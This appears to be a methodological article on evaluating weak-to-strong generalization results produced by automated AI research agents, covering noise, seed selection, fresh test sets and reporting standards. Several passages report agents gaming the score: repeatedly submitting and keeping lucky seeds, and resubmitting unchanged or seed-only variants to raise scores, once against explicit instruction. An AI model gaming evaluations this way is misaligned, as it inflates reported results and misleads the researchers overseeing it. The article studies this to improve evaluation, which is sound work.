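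The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which the researchers judged to be within the noise floor, though they don't give the floor's size. If separate runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true gain of 0.5 points with 80% probability would take about 63 runs of each method. A less precise trial can't distinguish a small benefit from none. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the strong model's preferences well enough, since they asked it only to name the better reply in a single token.

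### How unlimited scoring selects lucky seeds

The researchers removed the test labels from the agents' working environments, but they set no limit on how often an agent could submit predictions and receive a PGR. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the highest test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The agent was in effect using the test set as a validation set, to choose between models.

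The highest score among many seeds is partly luck, as is the score of the best checkpoint in a run. The table shows how far the highest score would exceed the true accuracy on average if all seeds had the same true accuracy and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Seeds tried | Expected excess of the best score, in points | PGR inflation, 10-point gap | PGR inflation, 5-point gap |
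|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

Training new models on the winner's labels can make the inflation worse. If the new models inherit some of the test answers that the winner got right by luck, selecting the best of them adds more lucky answers.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the same bias on 1,965 tabular datasets. Training a random forest involves chance, and reporting only the best seed raised its AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10 and 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression produced the same model with every seed, so it showed no inflation. In another experiment, the inflation from taking the best of ten seeds was 0.059 on samples of 2,000 rows but only 0.007 on samples of 5,000. The larger samples came from a different group of datasets, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

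Picking the best of several model configurations still raised AUC by 0.039 on 10,000 rows. Roth attributes this remaining gain to real differences between configurations, which a bigger test set doesn't remove.

Seeds can also differ in true accuracy. On average, the share of a winning seed's lead that carries over to new items is roughly the variance in true accuracy divided by the variance in measured scores. This share is about 7% for the smaller BERT model that Jordan fine-tuned, so choosing a seed would mostly fit the test set. It is about 86% for the larger one, which makes it reasonable to repeat the training to find a good run. The selected score overstates the chosen model's accuracy in both cases, but by much less for the larger model.

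### Why a fresh test set helps

A fresh test set removes this bias because its items weren't used to choose the student. Suppose 16 students all have a true accuracy of 65%, and their scores vary with the sample of test items, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score should be about 66.8%, which would raise the PGR over the original 10-point gap from 0.50 to 0.68. On new items, the chosen student should again score about 65%, apart from new sampling error. If the developer then resumes the search and uses the new score to choose again, the second test set also becomes a validation set.

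Limiting the number of submissions is less effective. Wen and colleagues found that only very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed the agents' exploitation of the test score. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept exploiting the score. The researchers therefore recommend testing discovered methods on entirely held-out datasets.

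Other automated research runs have had the same problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report on experiments at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that judged that its score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. One reader had told an agent that only its score on a separate, hidden test set mattered, but its last 13 submissions still differed only in their seeds, as it tried to improve its validation score. A separate test set may not prevent this behaviour, but it keeps lucky validation scores out of the final figure.

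Chen, Wen and Kirchner separated the stages more strictly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Their agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in small models, and saw scores from only one group of benchmarks. The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones with Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in selection. Some agents resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a higher score, and the researchers excluded those runs.

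Their main measure resembles PGR, but its upper reference point is a perfect score instead of a trained ceiling model. This removes the ceiling's noise and usually leaves a wider gap, but the model may be unable to reach a result of 1.

Testing on new items can show whether a particular trained model is good, but judging the method requires training again with new seeds and possibly rewriting the code. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared programs that automated researchers had selected by score with new programs based on the same ideas. Across 31 tabular tasks, the selected programs scored 0.38 points higher in one version of the experiment and 0.45 in the other, with wide intervals (0.08 to 0.82 and 0.05 to 1.12). Part of a selected program's advantage may therefore come from its particular implementation rather than the idea behind it.

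### Choosing one seed or averaging sixteen

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 students with different seeds and combined their predictions. For each test item, it discarded the highest and lowest 15% of predictions and averaged the rest. Unlike choosing a lucky seed, this method uses every run regardless of its test score, and anyone can repeat it on new data without test labels. Averaging also cancels some of the individual students' random mistakes, so the combined model can be more accurate than a typical student.

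The combined model's score is still a single result, so estimating how much it varies requires several groups of 16 students. Averaging the 16 students' separate scores instead estimates how well one student usually does. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, that average has a standard error of 0.25 points.

Combining models can also raise PGR for reasons unrelated to weak labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, a single ceiling model scores 70%, and a student that combines 16 models scores 69%, for a PGR of 0.90. If combining 16 ceiling models raises their accuracy to 72%, PGR against the combined ceiling falls to 0.75. Building the ceiling the same way as the student separates the benefit of averaging from what the student recovered from its labels.

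### What a result should report

- The number of seeds for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, and which students share a supervisor.
- The rule for stopping training and whether it used weak or correct labels, since correct ones raise PGR.
- The number of configurations tried, including discarded methods and seeds. Chen and colleagues show every method their agents proposed, between 44 and 221 for each type of failure.
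- The raw accuracies of all three models beside PGR, with their standard errors. If PGR uses another measure, as in EleutherAI's replication with AUC, the report should give those scores too.
- The result on a test set that played no part in any choice. Burns and colleagues checked correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout.
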